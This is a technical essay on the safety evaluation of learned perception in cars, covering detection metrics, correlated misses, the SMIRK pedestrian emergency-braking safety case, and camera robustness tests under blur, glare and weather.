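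### Lane lines and the driver's patience

When lane departure warning misses a line, the driver gets no warning, and a car with lane keeping assistance also stops correcting its course. Many cars show on the dashboard that they cannot detect the lines. That helps a driver who checks, but someone who is falling asleep will not see it.

An error in the detected lane line shifts the moment of the warning. Suppose the system warns 0.8 seconds before the wheel crosses the line, the car drifts at 0.5 metres per second, and the fitted curve lies 0.3 metres outside the real line. The warning then comes 0.6 seconds late, which leaves 0.2 seconds to react. A curve that lies too far inside causes early or needless warnings. Lane keeping assistance may also steer towards the wrong path, for example where old markings remain visible at roadworks. A driver with both hands on the wheel can normally resist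 the steering force, but a driver with one hand resting on it will notice later.

A single false lane departure warning does almost no harm, but repeated ones can lead a driver to switch the function off and lose the warnings even on roads where the detector works well. Real unintended departures are rare enough that even infrequent false warnings can outnumber them. As a hypothetical example, if a driver drifts once every 500 kilometres and the system gives a false warning every 50, ten of every eleven warnings are false.

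Few measures of safety exist for lane detection. *EPSM* (2025) describes one by Gamerdinger and colleagues that combines how far ahead the detector finds the line, how far sideways it misplaces the line, the speed limit and the type of neighbouring lane. The result falls into one of five categories. Including the neighbouring lane makes sense because drifting towards oncoming traffic is worse than drifting onto a hard shoulder. The measure does not account for whether another vehicle is there.

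### Misses that come in runs

The effect of a miss rate depends on how the misses are spread over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 7 percent of images, and the system fails to confirm him if it misses him in at least three of five images. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

Σ C(5,k) · 0.07ᵏ · 0.93⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 3 to 5

or 0.31 percent. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a person in all five images or in none, it is 7 percent. The score per image is the same in both cases, but the second system fails 23 times as often.

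Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, but not close to independence. In the tenth of a second between two images, a walking pedestrian moves about 14 centimetres, while her coat, the wall behind her and the sun behind her stay the same. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so whatever made it miss her once will probably make it miss her again. Sensor noise and raindrops change from image to image, and they cause the scattered misses that a tracker handles well.

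A small group of hard-to-detect pedestrians is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose one pedestrian in twenty belongs to this group, and the detector misses those pedestrians in 90 percent of images and all others in 2.6 percent. The average miss rate is still 7 percent, but the system now fails to confirm about 5 percent of pedestrians, nearly all of them from the hard-to-detect group. Lowering the average by training on more ordinary pedestrians would hardly reduce these failures.

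Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, tried to carry such numbers all the way from a detector to a collision rate. Their example is a self-driving car with a laser scanner that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. From physics and simulation, they found that a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds at the worst moment, 19.65 metres from the stopped car, is enough to cause a crash. At ten scans a second, that is five scans. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so at least 14 misses have to occur during an approach of at most 55 scans. With a miss rate p per scan and independent errors, the probability is at most

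Σ C(55,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues measured p on a public data set as 5.2 percent in ordinary scenes and 4.5 percent in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used upper bounds of 6.7 and 11 percent. The crowded figure rose so much because it came from only 67 scans, and those scans account for most of the final result. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the bound is about one failure in 10,000 approaches. They assume a stopped car every 500 metres, which gives one collision per 5,000 kilometres. This upper limit rests on cautious assumptions, but it is far too high to support a claim of safety.

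More test data would greatly improve the bound. At the measured rate of 5.2 percent, the formula gives about 6 failures in 10 million ordinary approaches, compared with about 115 in 10 million at the upper bound of 6.7 percent. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and Salay and colleagues say that this does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one scan is likely to miss it in every scan. If one stopped car in 1,000 were that unusual, it would add one failure per 1,000 approaches, ten times the whole calculated bound. The number of such cars therefore matters more than the binomial formula, and it is hard to estimate from 1,546 test scans of mostly ordinary cars.

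### Two sensors with one blind spot

Multiplying the error rates of two sensors also assumes that their errors are independent. If a camera and a radar each miss 5 percent of pedestrians independently, a system that requires both to report a pedestrian misses 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, while one that accepts either report misses 0.05², or 0.25 percent. Accepting either report causes more false activations, but requiring both means waiting for the slower sensor, which can use up much of a 0.62-second budget.

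A second sensor helps when the cause of a miss affects only the first. Low sun, for example, blinds a camera but not a radar. Other causes affect both sensors, such as a parked van that hides a child from the camera and blocks most of the radar signal. A person crouching beside the van appears small in the camera image and returns a weak radar echo next to the van's strong one. Both sensors also send their data to the same software, which can fail to match their detections if a mounting angle is wrong or there is a timing error.

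Suppose a common cause is present in 5 percent of encounters and makes each sensor miss half the pedestrians in them. If each sensor still misses 5 percent overall, it must miss about 2.6 percent in the remaining encounters. Accepting a detection from either sensor leaves 1.3 percent of pedestrians undetected, about five times the figure for independent sensors. Requiring a detection from both leaves 8.7 percent undetected, slightly fewer than with independent sensors, because more of the misses coincide. Only tests with both sensors running together can reveal these differences, since each sensor's own miss rate is still 5 percent.

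### Why average precision is a poor guide

Developers usually rank detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give the usual summary over thresholds n:

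AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

Mean average precision then averages this over classes such as pedestrians and cars. The score is useful for comparing general-purpose detectors, but a detector in a car runs at one threshold, and the one with the higher average may be worse at that threshold. The score also does not measure how misses cluster over time and, like the standard training penalty, counts every object equally.

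Most perception errors have no serious consequence. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for scenes that expose weak perception in Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Only 11 of 1,200 simulation rounds ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination. In one, Apollo hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect at close range, and in another it braked for an obstacle that did not exist. A score that counts every error therefore counts mostly harmless ones, so a developer can improve it without fixing the few that cause failures like these.

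### Scores that weigh the consequences

Salay and colleagues derive their measure from the hazard. In 2019 Salay, Angus and Czarnecki had already proposed a safety analysis method for perception components, a version of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out the effect of each on the whole. *The missing link* pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it, and then identifies the error in a single image from which those sequences are built. The measure is

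m = (test images with that error) / (all test images of that situation)

When the hazard is a stopped car directly ahead, the only perception error that matters is failing to detect it. Engineers can trace a measure of this error to a collision, but they need a separate analysis for every hazard and have no measure for any hazard they overlook.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi keep precision and recall but weight each object by how critical it is. They assume that the car and the object both hold their speed and direction, and calculate the present distance, the closest distance the two will reach and the time until then. Each quantity gives a weight between 0 and 1, which falls to zero beyond a chosen limit, and *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the overall weight κ as a linear combination of the three. Recall then becomes

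R_S = (sum of κ over detected real objects) / (sum of κ over all real objects)

Suppose a pedestrian in the car's path has a weight of 0.9 and nine departing cars have weights of 0.05 each. A detector that finds only the nine cars has an ordinary recall of 90 percent and a weighted recall of 33 percent. One that finds the pedestrian and four cars has an ordinary recall of 50 percent and a weighted recall of 81 percent. Precision is weighted similarly, so falsely detected objects in the car's path lower it more than distant ones. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public driving data set, and found that in several settings the detector ranked best by the usual measure was no longer preferable. Those settings include the limits for distance and time, so the choice of limits can affect which detector ranks first.

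Lyssenko and colleagues apply the idea to pedestrians in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024). Their weight combines distance to the car with a time to collision that allows for uncertain movement, and counts time to collision twice. Distance is included because time to collision can be misleadingly long when a slow car is right beside a pedestrian. They use the weight in training as well as evaluation, so the network is penalized more for missing someone close to the car.

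Planner-based measures leave the weighting to driving software. Philion and colleagues, in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), run a trained planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. They then compare the two probability distributions for the car's future position xₜ:

PKL = Σₜ KL( p(xₜ | true objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects) )

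The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Missing a parked car in a side street changes the plan very little, while missing a pedestrian ahead changes it a lot. Non-experts agreed with this measure significantly more often than with the standard ones, but their opinion of which error looks worse is not evidence about crashes. The scores also depend on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that only scores from the same planner are comparable. A planner that reacts too little to pedestrians would make a poor pedestrian detector look good.

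None of these scores corresponds directly to the braking budget. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) comes closer, because it measures the time from when an object enters the safety-critical area until the detector finds it. Its time factor drops to zero once an emergency stop could no longer help. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures errors by their effect on driving. It scores a false detection by how much speed the car would lose needlessly, and a missed object by how hard the car would later have to brake. Scoring the two separately seems right for emergency braking, since a combined score could improve just because the developers moved the threshold.

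### Whether the scores predict collisions

A safety score is useful evidence only if detectors that score better also crash less. Testing this requires closed-loop driving, in which the car acts on what it perceives and the scene changes in response. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems' scores on recorded data with how well they drove in simulation. The distance between planned and recorded paths did not predict driving quality (a rank correlation of −0.36). A composite score that includes safety predicted it well (0.90), but the collision component of that score was a weaker predictor (0.45) because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum on it. These correlations are rough because they come from only eight systems.

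*iPad* (2025) reports that, over 20 training stages of one driving system, better collision scores on recorded data were associated with worse driving in simulation. A likely reason is that vehicles in a replayed recording do not react to the car. Both studies score planned driving, though, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the relevance-weighted pedestrian scores.

There is some evidence that an object's position can matter more than the type of error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, missing or inventing objects multiplied the odds of an accident by about 6 when the target was the first car on a crossing street, but reduced them to about a quarter when it was the third. This supports weighting errors by relevance in principle, but the weights are hard to choose because the result probably depended on the speeds and positions in that one scene.

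Collisions are so rare that even a well-designed experiment may not distinguish between two detectors. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) ran the same detection network in five simulated camera systems, which differed in the part of the image the network examined and at what resolution. Each system drove 465 times. The best system had 2 collisions that braking could have prevented, the reference system had 5, and the worst had 8. The paper limits its conclusions to braking behaviour. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 about one time in nine. Distinguishing the best system's rate from the reference system's would take nearly 3,000 drives with each, and the experiment would still miss a real difference of that size one time in five.

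## A complete safety case for a learned pedestrian brake

The fullest public example of such an argument is the one for SMIRK, the pedestrian AEB demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues developed it in a two-year Swedish project and published the code, 185 gigabytes of images and the complete safety case, so anyone can check the claims against the evidence. They warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what. This concern may help explain why such documents are rare.

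The safety case covers the pedestrian recognition component, which consists of the YOLO detector, a second network that monitors it and some handwritten rules. The safety case does not cover the radar, the brakes or the simulated car.

### Six stages and 34 documents

The project followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer templates for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

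1. Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. They turn these into requirements that they can test a model against.
3. They specify, collect and check the data.
4. Developers train the model and test it on images set aside for their own use.
5. People who did not build the model test it on images that had no influence on its development.
6. Engineers put the model back into the whole system and test that.

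The process produces 34 documents and other items, which AMLAS calls artefacts. Twelve are argument templates and finished arguments. The arguments refer to the other 22, which include the requirements, three sets of images, the model, logs and test results. Some of this evidence is human judgement. For example, reviewers from the partner organisations separately read the requirements and the data specification, noted problems and then met to go through them.

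*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and offering few tools to manage the evidence. The first criticism applies to SMIRK. Its sixth argument includes a claim that the component will keep meeting its requirements in operation, supported mainly by the monitoring network.

### From two hazards to six targets

In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as more severe and ghost braking as harder for the driver to control. They do not report an exposure rating, so readers cannot derive an integrity level under ISO 26262.

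SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two requirements from this. The "if" requires SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds, and the "only if" requires it to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement differs from rejecting everything that is not a pedestrian, because a life-size photograph of a man in a suit may closely resemble the training data, while a real person in a rain cape may not.

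Six measurable targets follow:

- Recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent.
- Miss them in at most 7 percent of images within 50 metres.
- Produce at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
- Place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
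- Process at least ten images a second.

The team took several of these numbers from earlier work and then checked that they suited SMIRK. The 93 percent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The five-image rule and the 50 centimetres come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which sets out requirements for a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing in daylight and uses real street images from JAAD, a public data set.

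Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They say that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop, which is reasonable if braking loses 10 km/h each second. However, they base the distance on comfortable braking that loses about 20 km/h each second, and that rate would stop the car in 25 metres. They allow one missed image in five because the next component ignores changes that last for a single image.

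That camera takes 30 images a second, so each missed image leaves a gap of a thirtieth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes ten, which makes the permitted gap three times as long. The original requirements also don't cover unnecessary stops, and they assume that nobody crosses away from the crossing. An emergency brake has to handle both unnecessary stops and people who cross elsewhere.

The five-image rule is also stricter than the 7 percent target. If errors are independent and the miss rate per image is p, the probability of two or more misses in five images is

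1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

To break the rule in less than 1 percent of sequences, a detector needs a miss rate of no more than about 3.3 percent. A detector that missed 7 percent would break it in 4.2 percent of sequences. The stricter of the two targets applies at the longer range, even though pedestrians are smaller in the image there. If misses tend to occur in consecutive images, the miss rate has to be lower still, down to 1 percent for a detector that finds a person in either all five images or none.

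SMIRK has plenty of time to meet its top requirement, because it brakes at full power as soon as it has recognised a pedestrian with less than 4 seconds left before a collision. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds but needs only about 21 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s². Braking this early would often be unnecessary on a real street, where pedestrians may stop at the kerb. In SMIRK's domain, every pedestrian either stands still or keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction.

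### Training data with eight people in it

Developers following AMLAS must specify requirements for the data as well as the model. SMIRK has twenty data requirements, which cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevant images show a road from the car's own camera position. Accurate labels enclose the whole pedestrian in a box no more than 10 percent larger than necessary. Gauerhof and colleagues had required a "sufficient range" of distances and pedestrians, which no reviewer can check. Borg and colleagues replaced this with explicit ranges, such as every distance from 10 to 100 metres and every pace up to 15 km/h.

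A script then generated the images. Eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue each appear in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. The figures cross the road from either side at seven angles, or move along it, at 1 to 4 metres per second while the car stands still. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, and these shapes represent everything that is not a pedestrian.

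Under the completeness requirement, the data must include every type of pedestrian found in the domain, but the team defined those types as whatever the catalogue contained, so the data were almost certain to meet it. The catalogue has no girls and no female road workers. The team did compare its mix with Swedish accident records, in which adult men make up 57 percent of the pedestrians killed. Its eight figures are four men (50 percent), three women (37.5 percent) and one child, a boy (12.5 percent).

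No human figure appears in more than one of the training, test and verification sets, which removes an obvious form of leakage. The training set shows two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, with cylinders as the only other objects. The developers tested the detector on two other figures, with spheres and cones. A different company ran the final verification on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, with cubes and pyramids. The verification set contains 208,884 images, but they show only these three different figures.

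Non-pedestrian examples were harder to supply. Real street video is full of bins, signs and trees, whereas a simulated road is empty until someone adds an object. Borg and colleagues found that the detector could learn to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only with the cylinders in its training images. They leave open how to specify such examples for synthetic data.

### How the monitor scores an image

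SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It usually rebuilds images like those in its training set well and others badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels xᵢ and the rebuilt pixels x̂ᵢ:

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If the score exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection as out-of-distribution and SMIRK does not brake. The team set this limit so that the monitor rejected about as many validation samples as there were real outliers.

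The team also had to choose which pixels to score. They first used the whole image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. A cone in the road, however, changed so few pixels that the background hid the difference. The final version scores only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. This makes it better at detecting unfamiliar objects, but it may be worse at detecting that the car has left its operational design domain.

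Even this version could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres. Beyond that distance, SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object the monitor has rejected once stays rejected. This filters out a cone that looks like a person in one image out of ten, but a single wrong rejection of a real pedestrian can also cancel automatic braking for the rest of the approach.

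*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 in which run-time monitors detect that the learned component has failed and put the system into a safe state. It is unclear what that state would be for an emergency brake, because the system may hit a person if it does not brake and may brake for nothing if it does. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, which is a poor fallback when the driver is looking elsewhere. A score that measures only how closely an object resembles the training images cannot settle whether an unfamiliar object is a person.

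### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues tested the detector with and without its monitor on the verification images.

| Target | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

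The first row understates the detector's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 percent. The detector met the position target, with a largest error of 12.8 centimetres.

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections. The team had chosen the detector's confidence threshold to meet that limit on the development images, where cylinders were the only objects besides people. When cones and spheres appeared in the developers' own test, a very small distribution shift, the rate rose to 0.42 percent. The monitor brings the rate well below the limit and rejects all the simple shapes.

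The monitor also rejects people, raising misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. It removes 307 false detections within 80 metres, so it adds about nine misses for each false detection it removes.

Nearly all the added misses, 2,546 of them, involve the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification set. He appears in the same scenarios as the businesswoman and the child, so he should be in about 29,000 of the 87,012 images of pedestrians within 50 metres. The monitor therefore rejected nearly 9 percent of his images, more than the 7 percent the target allows. The likely reason is his work clothes, since the autoencoder was trained only on casual and office wear.

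Borg and colleagues report the slice but do not apply the 7 percent target to it. They do apply the target to children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and find a miss rate of 0.81 percent within 50 metres. Children have a high miss rate only beyond 80 metres, which is outside the domain. One of SMIRK's own requirements is to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the results for the construction worker suggest that SMIRK does not meet this requirement. In the developers' earlier test, which used only casual and office clothes, the monitor added just 20 misses within 50 metres.

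The detection rate is lowest for pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the image. The detector finds 84 percent of them, and 78 percent with the monitor. These 1,031 images are about half a percent of all pedestrian images, so they barely affect the average detection rate. They still matter, because someone who steps into view close to the car first appears at the edge of the image.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but its result for the five-image rule exceeds the limit in the written requirement. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3 percent, and passed because the test used a limit of 3 percent.

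The same counts show that misses cluster strongly. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images. If those misses were independent, about three sequences of five images would contain two or more of them, but 201 did. With the monitor, such sequences would make up 0.4 percent of the total if misses were independent, about a sixth of the measured share.

### Thirty-eight scenarios with the brakes connected

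The last stage tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a simple shape. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. The results were the same when the team varied the numerical settings by up to 10 percent. By the formula for failure-free tests, 25 successes in 25 independent trials would support a claim of at least 89 percent reliability, but these scenarios are hardly a random sample.

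The team used pairwise testing to reduce 2,430 possible combinations of settings to 25. This method is meant to include every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, at least once. However, 25 combinations cannot cover every pair, because the six appearances and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs.

Two of the 25 scenarios ended in a collision. They still count as passes, because the only pass criterion is that SMIRK starts to brake. In one, a pedestrian starts 15 metres away and the car hits them at 11 km/h. In the other, a woman 20 metres ahead runs towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and it hits her at nearly full speed. This is the only scenario in which anyone moves straight towards the car.

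Immediate full braking should have narrowly prevented the second collision. At 9 m/s², the car would stop in about 14 metres, and the woman would run about 5 metres in that time. The team reports no delay between the trigger and the braking command, but it starts timing only when the radar component reports a time to collision below 4 seconds. Its measurement would therefore miss a late radar report or a delay in the brakes' response. A safety case limited to the learned component can be sound even if the whole system fails to protect this pedestrian.

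### What night, rain and traffic would cost

All this evidence applies to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Repeating the pedestrian scenarios for all 20 combinations of five kinds of light (day, low sun, street lighting, low beam and high beam) and four kinds of weather (clear, rain, snow and fog) would take 98,560 scenarios and about 3.7 terabytes of images.

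Simulated scenes would be fairly cheap to generate, but it would be expensive to show that simulated headlight glare on a wet road affects the network as real glare does. Real tests would have to support that claim, and demonstrating a 99 percent success rate in each of the 20 conditions would require 299 failure-free trials per condition, or 5,980 staged emergencies. Pairwise testing would avoid most of the repetition, but it does not guarantee coverage of every combination of three settings, so it might never include a child at night in the rain.

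Public data would fill few of these gaps. Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian data sets published between 2010 and 2020, of which three include rain and three include night scenes. According to the data sets' publications, none covers snow or fog, and none of the three with night scenes records whether the headlights were on low or high beam.

Hsu also analysed track tests of 11 cars from model year 2020 to see whether they warned of a pedestrian ahead. Each car approached a mannequin with moving arms at 40 km/h. Totals calculated from Hsu's tables show that the cars warned in 92 percent of runs by day, 83 percent at night with high beam and 67 percent at night with low beam. Two cars that had warned in nearly every daytime run each had 11 runs with low beam and warned in none of them. A third car never warned of a crossing pedestrian in any light, but by day it always warned of one standing or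 walking away.

These results show how much light can matter, but they provide little evidence about a particular network. Hsu treats a warning as a sign of detection, but a car may detect a pedestrian without warning. The data sets in the review may also be unrelated to the tested cars. Another weakness is that Hsu's statistical test checks whether a car responds equally often to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians, so the two cars that never warned with low beam count as consistent.

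The owner's manuals suggest what limits the makers expected detection to have. The cases listed as possible trouble include people under 1 metre tall, people carrying luggage or an umbrella, wheelchair users and anyone whose clothes blend into the background. SMIRK likewise excludes people sitting or lying in the road. Such exclusions narrow the safety claim, but cars may still encounter the people excluded.

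Handling traffic would require changes to SMIRK itself. Its rule that a rejected object stays rejected works only when there is one object, so the system would need to distinguish between several. Parked cars would hide people in ways that the edge of the image does not. The hazard analysis would need new evidence on ghost braking, because the main danger of ghost braking is a rear-end collision and SMIRK's road has no following car. Animals, signs, bins and other vehicles would have to replace the five simple shapes.

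### Work that uses the newer standards

SMIRK's safety case and the work of Gauerhof and colleagues are early attempts. SMIRK's appeared in 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes a larger German project that set out to develop an exemplary assurance argument for pedestrian detection. The project had 28 partners, according to Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*. In a doctoral thesis defended in December 2025, Feifel proposes a method for building a structured safety argument for camera-based pedestrian detection with deep networks.

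*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned component that estimates a battery's charge. It leaves out ISO 21448 on the grounds that the system has no complex sensors, so it does not address the hardest part of a pedestrian detector's safety case.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI-based driving feature. It lists the sources from which engineers should derive requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses of the learned system and insufficiencies found in operation. SMIRK has never been in operation, but its tests revealed a similar insufficiency, the rejection of a construction worker. Under this approach, that finding would lead to a new requirement on work clothing, then new training images and another round of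 verification.

The newer standard does not tell engineers how to choose the error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the learned part. The objection concerns cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away, but it also applies to SMIRK. Borg and colleagues never state how many missed pedestrians per million kilometres would be acceptable, so nobody can work out whether 93 percent is strict enough.

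## Experiments on camera images and sensor input

Testing the construction worker, the businesswoman and the child in the same scenarios revealed SMIRK's trouble with work clothes. Many experiments on perception networks similarly keep the network unchanged, alter the images it receives and measure how much worse its output becomes. Since nobody can read a network's rules, this is the most direct way to look for triggering conditions.

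### Between the road and the network

A camera sensor counts photons, and the count varies at random by about its square root. This random error is about 1 percent for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and about 10 percent for one that collects 100 at dusk. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A processing chip then reduces noise, brightens dark areas and often compresses the picture. These steps change the pixel values that the network receives, so an update to the chip's software could cause a distribution shift even if road conditions stay the same.

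In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested LaneATT, a network that finds lane lines, on images altered by noise, blur, compression, sensor faults, weather, or changes in brightness or contrast. A version trained specifically to withstand disturbances was 74 to 88 percent accurate, depending on the type of disturbance. Versions trained in other ways scored 1 or 2 points lower on several types.

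The windscreen affects the image before the camera does. It is curved and varies slightly in thickness, so it acts as an extra lens. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, calculated what a given windscreen would do to an image:

I′ = h ∗ I

Here I is the clean image, h is the blurred spot that the optics make from a single point of light, and ∗ means applying this blur to every point in the image. They blurred images for two networks, a public one trained on pictures from a camera on a car's roof with no glass in front of it, and one from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. Defocus harmed both networks more than astigmatism did, which blurs an image more in one direction than in another.

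The measures carmakers use to accept or reject windscreens predicted network performance poorly. Windscreens with the same refractive power could give quite different network scores, partly because engineers measure that power only horizontally and vertically and miss diagonal blur. The Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of a blurred point of light with that produced by a perfect lens, tracked the networks' performance more closely. Each simulated windscreen was tested on only 20 or 40 images, so the relationship needs checking on more data. Wolf and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which windscreen blur reduced a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy by up to ten percent.

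Blur also made the public network more overconfident. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) proposes correcting a network's confidence scores using the measured optical properties of the camera and glass. This would help as the windscreen ages, heats up or collects stone chips, but it cannot restore detail lost to blur. A standard blur filter is a poor substitute for a real lens. *SOLAS* (2025) simulated a lens and found that its blur varied across the picture, with distortions towards the edges, where a person stepping off the kerb close to the car first appears.

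Dirt on a camera completely blocks part of its view. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) trains networks to mark dirt pixel by pixel, whereas earlier work classified only whole tiles of the image. CARIAD's network also has an output for blocked regions. A car can use this information to warn the driver or clean the camera, but not to determine how many pedestrians the dirt has hidden.

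A misaligned camera can still take sharp pictures, so the detector may find every pedestrian but the car may misjudge where they are. An error of 0.2 degrees in the camera's assumed tilt can have the same effect as a bounding box that ends four pixels too high, which makes a pedestrian 43 metres away seem about 5 metres farther away. A sideways error of 1 degree shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 40 metres away by 70 centimetres. Software can correct a constant error, but the car's tilt changes when it carries heavy luggage or brakes hard.

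Changing to a different camera is harder to study, because the roads and the labels usually change with it. Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT on three public sets of real images and then tested it on images from a simulator. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 21 to 48 points. When tested on real images, versions trained in the simulator scored only 5 to 7 points below those trained on real images. Only this second result fits Zhang and colleagues' judgment that the gap between simulated and real images is comparatively small. The simulator's test set contains deliberately misleading scenes, which probably explain about 10 points of the larger drop. The rest could come from the camera, the rendering, the roads or how people drew the labels.

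### Darkness and glare

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight published pedestrian detectors on four sets of real street images. On average, the detectors missed 19 percent of adults by day and 38 percent at night, but the results varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN, which recognises many kinds of object, missed 4.5 percent by day and 7.3 percent at night, while ALFNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 27 percent and 65 percent. Developers commonly train specialised detectors on CityPersons, a data set with no night images. If these detectors were trained that way, much of their decline at night is due to distribution shift, which suitable training data could reduce. The day and night images also show different people on different streets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of darkness.

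*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested how glare from flashing emergency lights affects car detection. The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked Honda fitted with the lights, which were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They then ran four research detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors reported the car with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, three detectors' scores at times dropped below 0.4, and in one pair of frames the SSD detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

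Strong light scatters inside a lens and changes the distribution of light and dark tones in the image. When the light flashes, the detector's confidence score rises and falls with it, so the detector can lose and regain the car several times. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem. Feldman and colleagues found the same fluctuation in recordings from other driver-assistance cameras, mainly in the dark. Their results show that flashing lights can disrupt a detector, but they do not establish how Tesla's detector responds, because the team had no access to it and used detectors trained on everyday photographs.

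### Artificial weather as a substitute for real weather

Public datasets contain few images of real bad weather. Of the images that Li and colleagues could classify by weather, 277 showed rain and 3,800 did not, and they left out fog and snow because there were too few examples. Most researchers therefore simulate bad weather with a corruption benchmark. They take labelled images, apply filters such as noise, blur, fog and snow at several strengths, and test the network again. The labels remain valid because the filters do not move the pedestrians. The best-known set, published in 2019 for image classifiers, has 15 such filters, none of them for rain, each at five strengths.

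The strength settings are partly arbitrary. When researchers extended these filters to object detection, they found the weakest setting too mild and the strongest too severe. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, instead sets the strength of its rain and snow by comparing statistics of the artificial images with those of real weather photographs. It accepts only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real ones. This makes the images statistically plausible, but does not show that a network that performs well on them will perform well in real rain.

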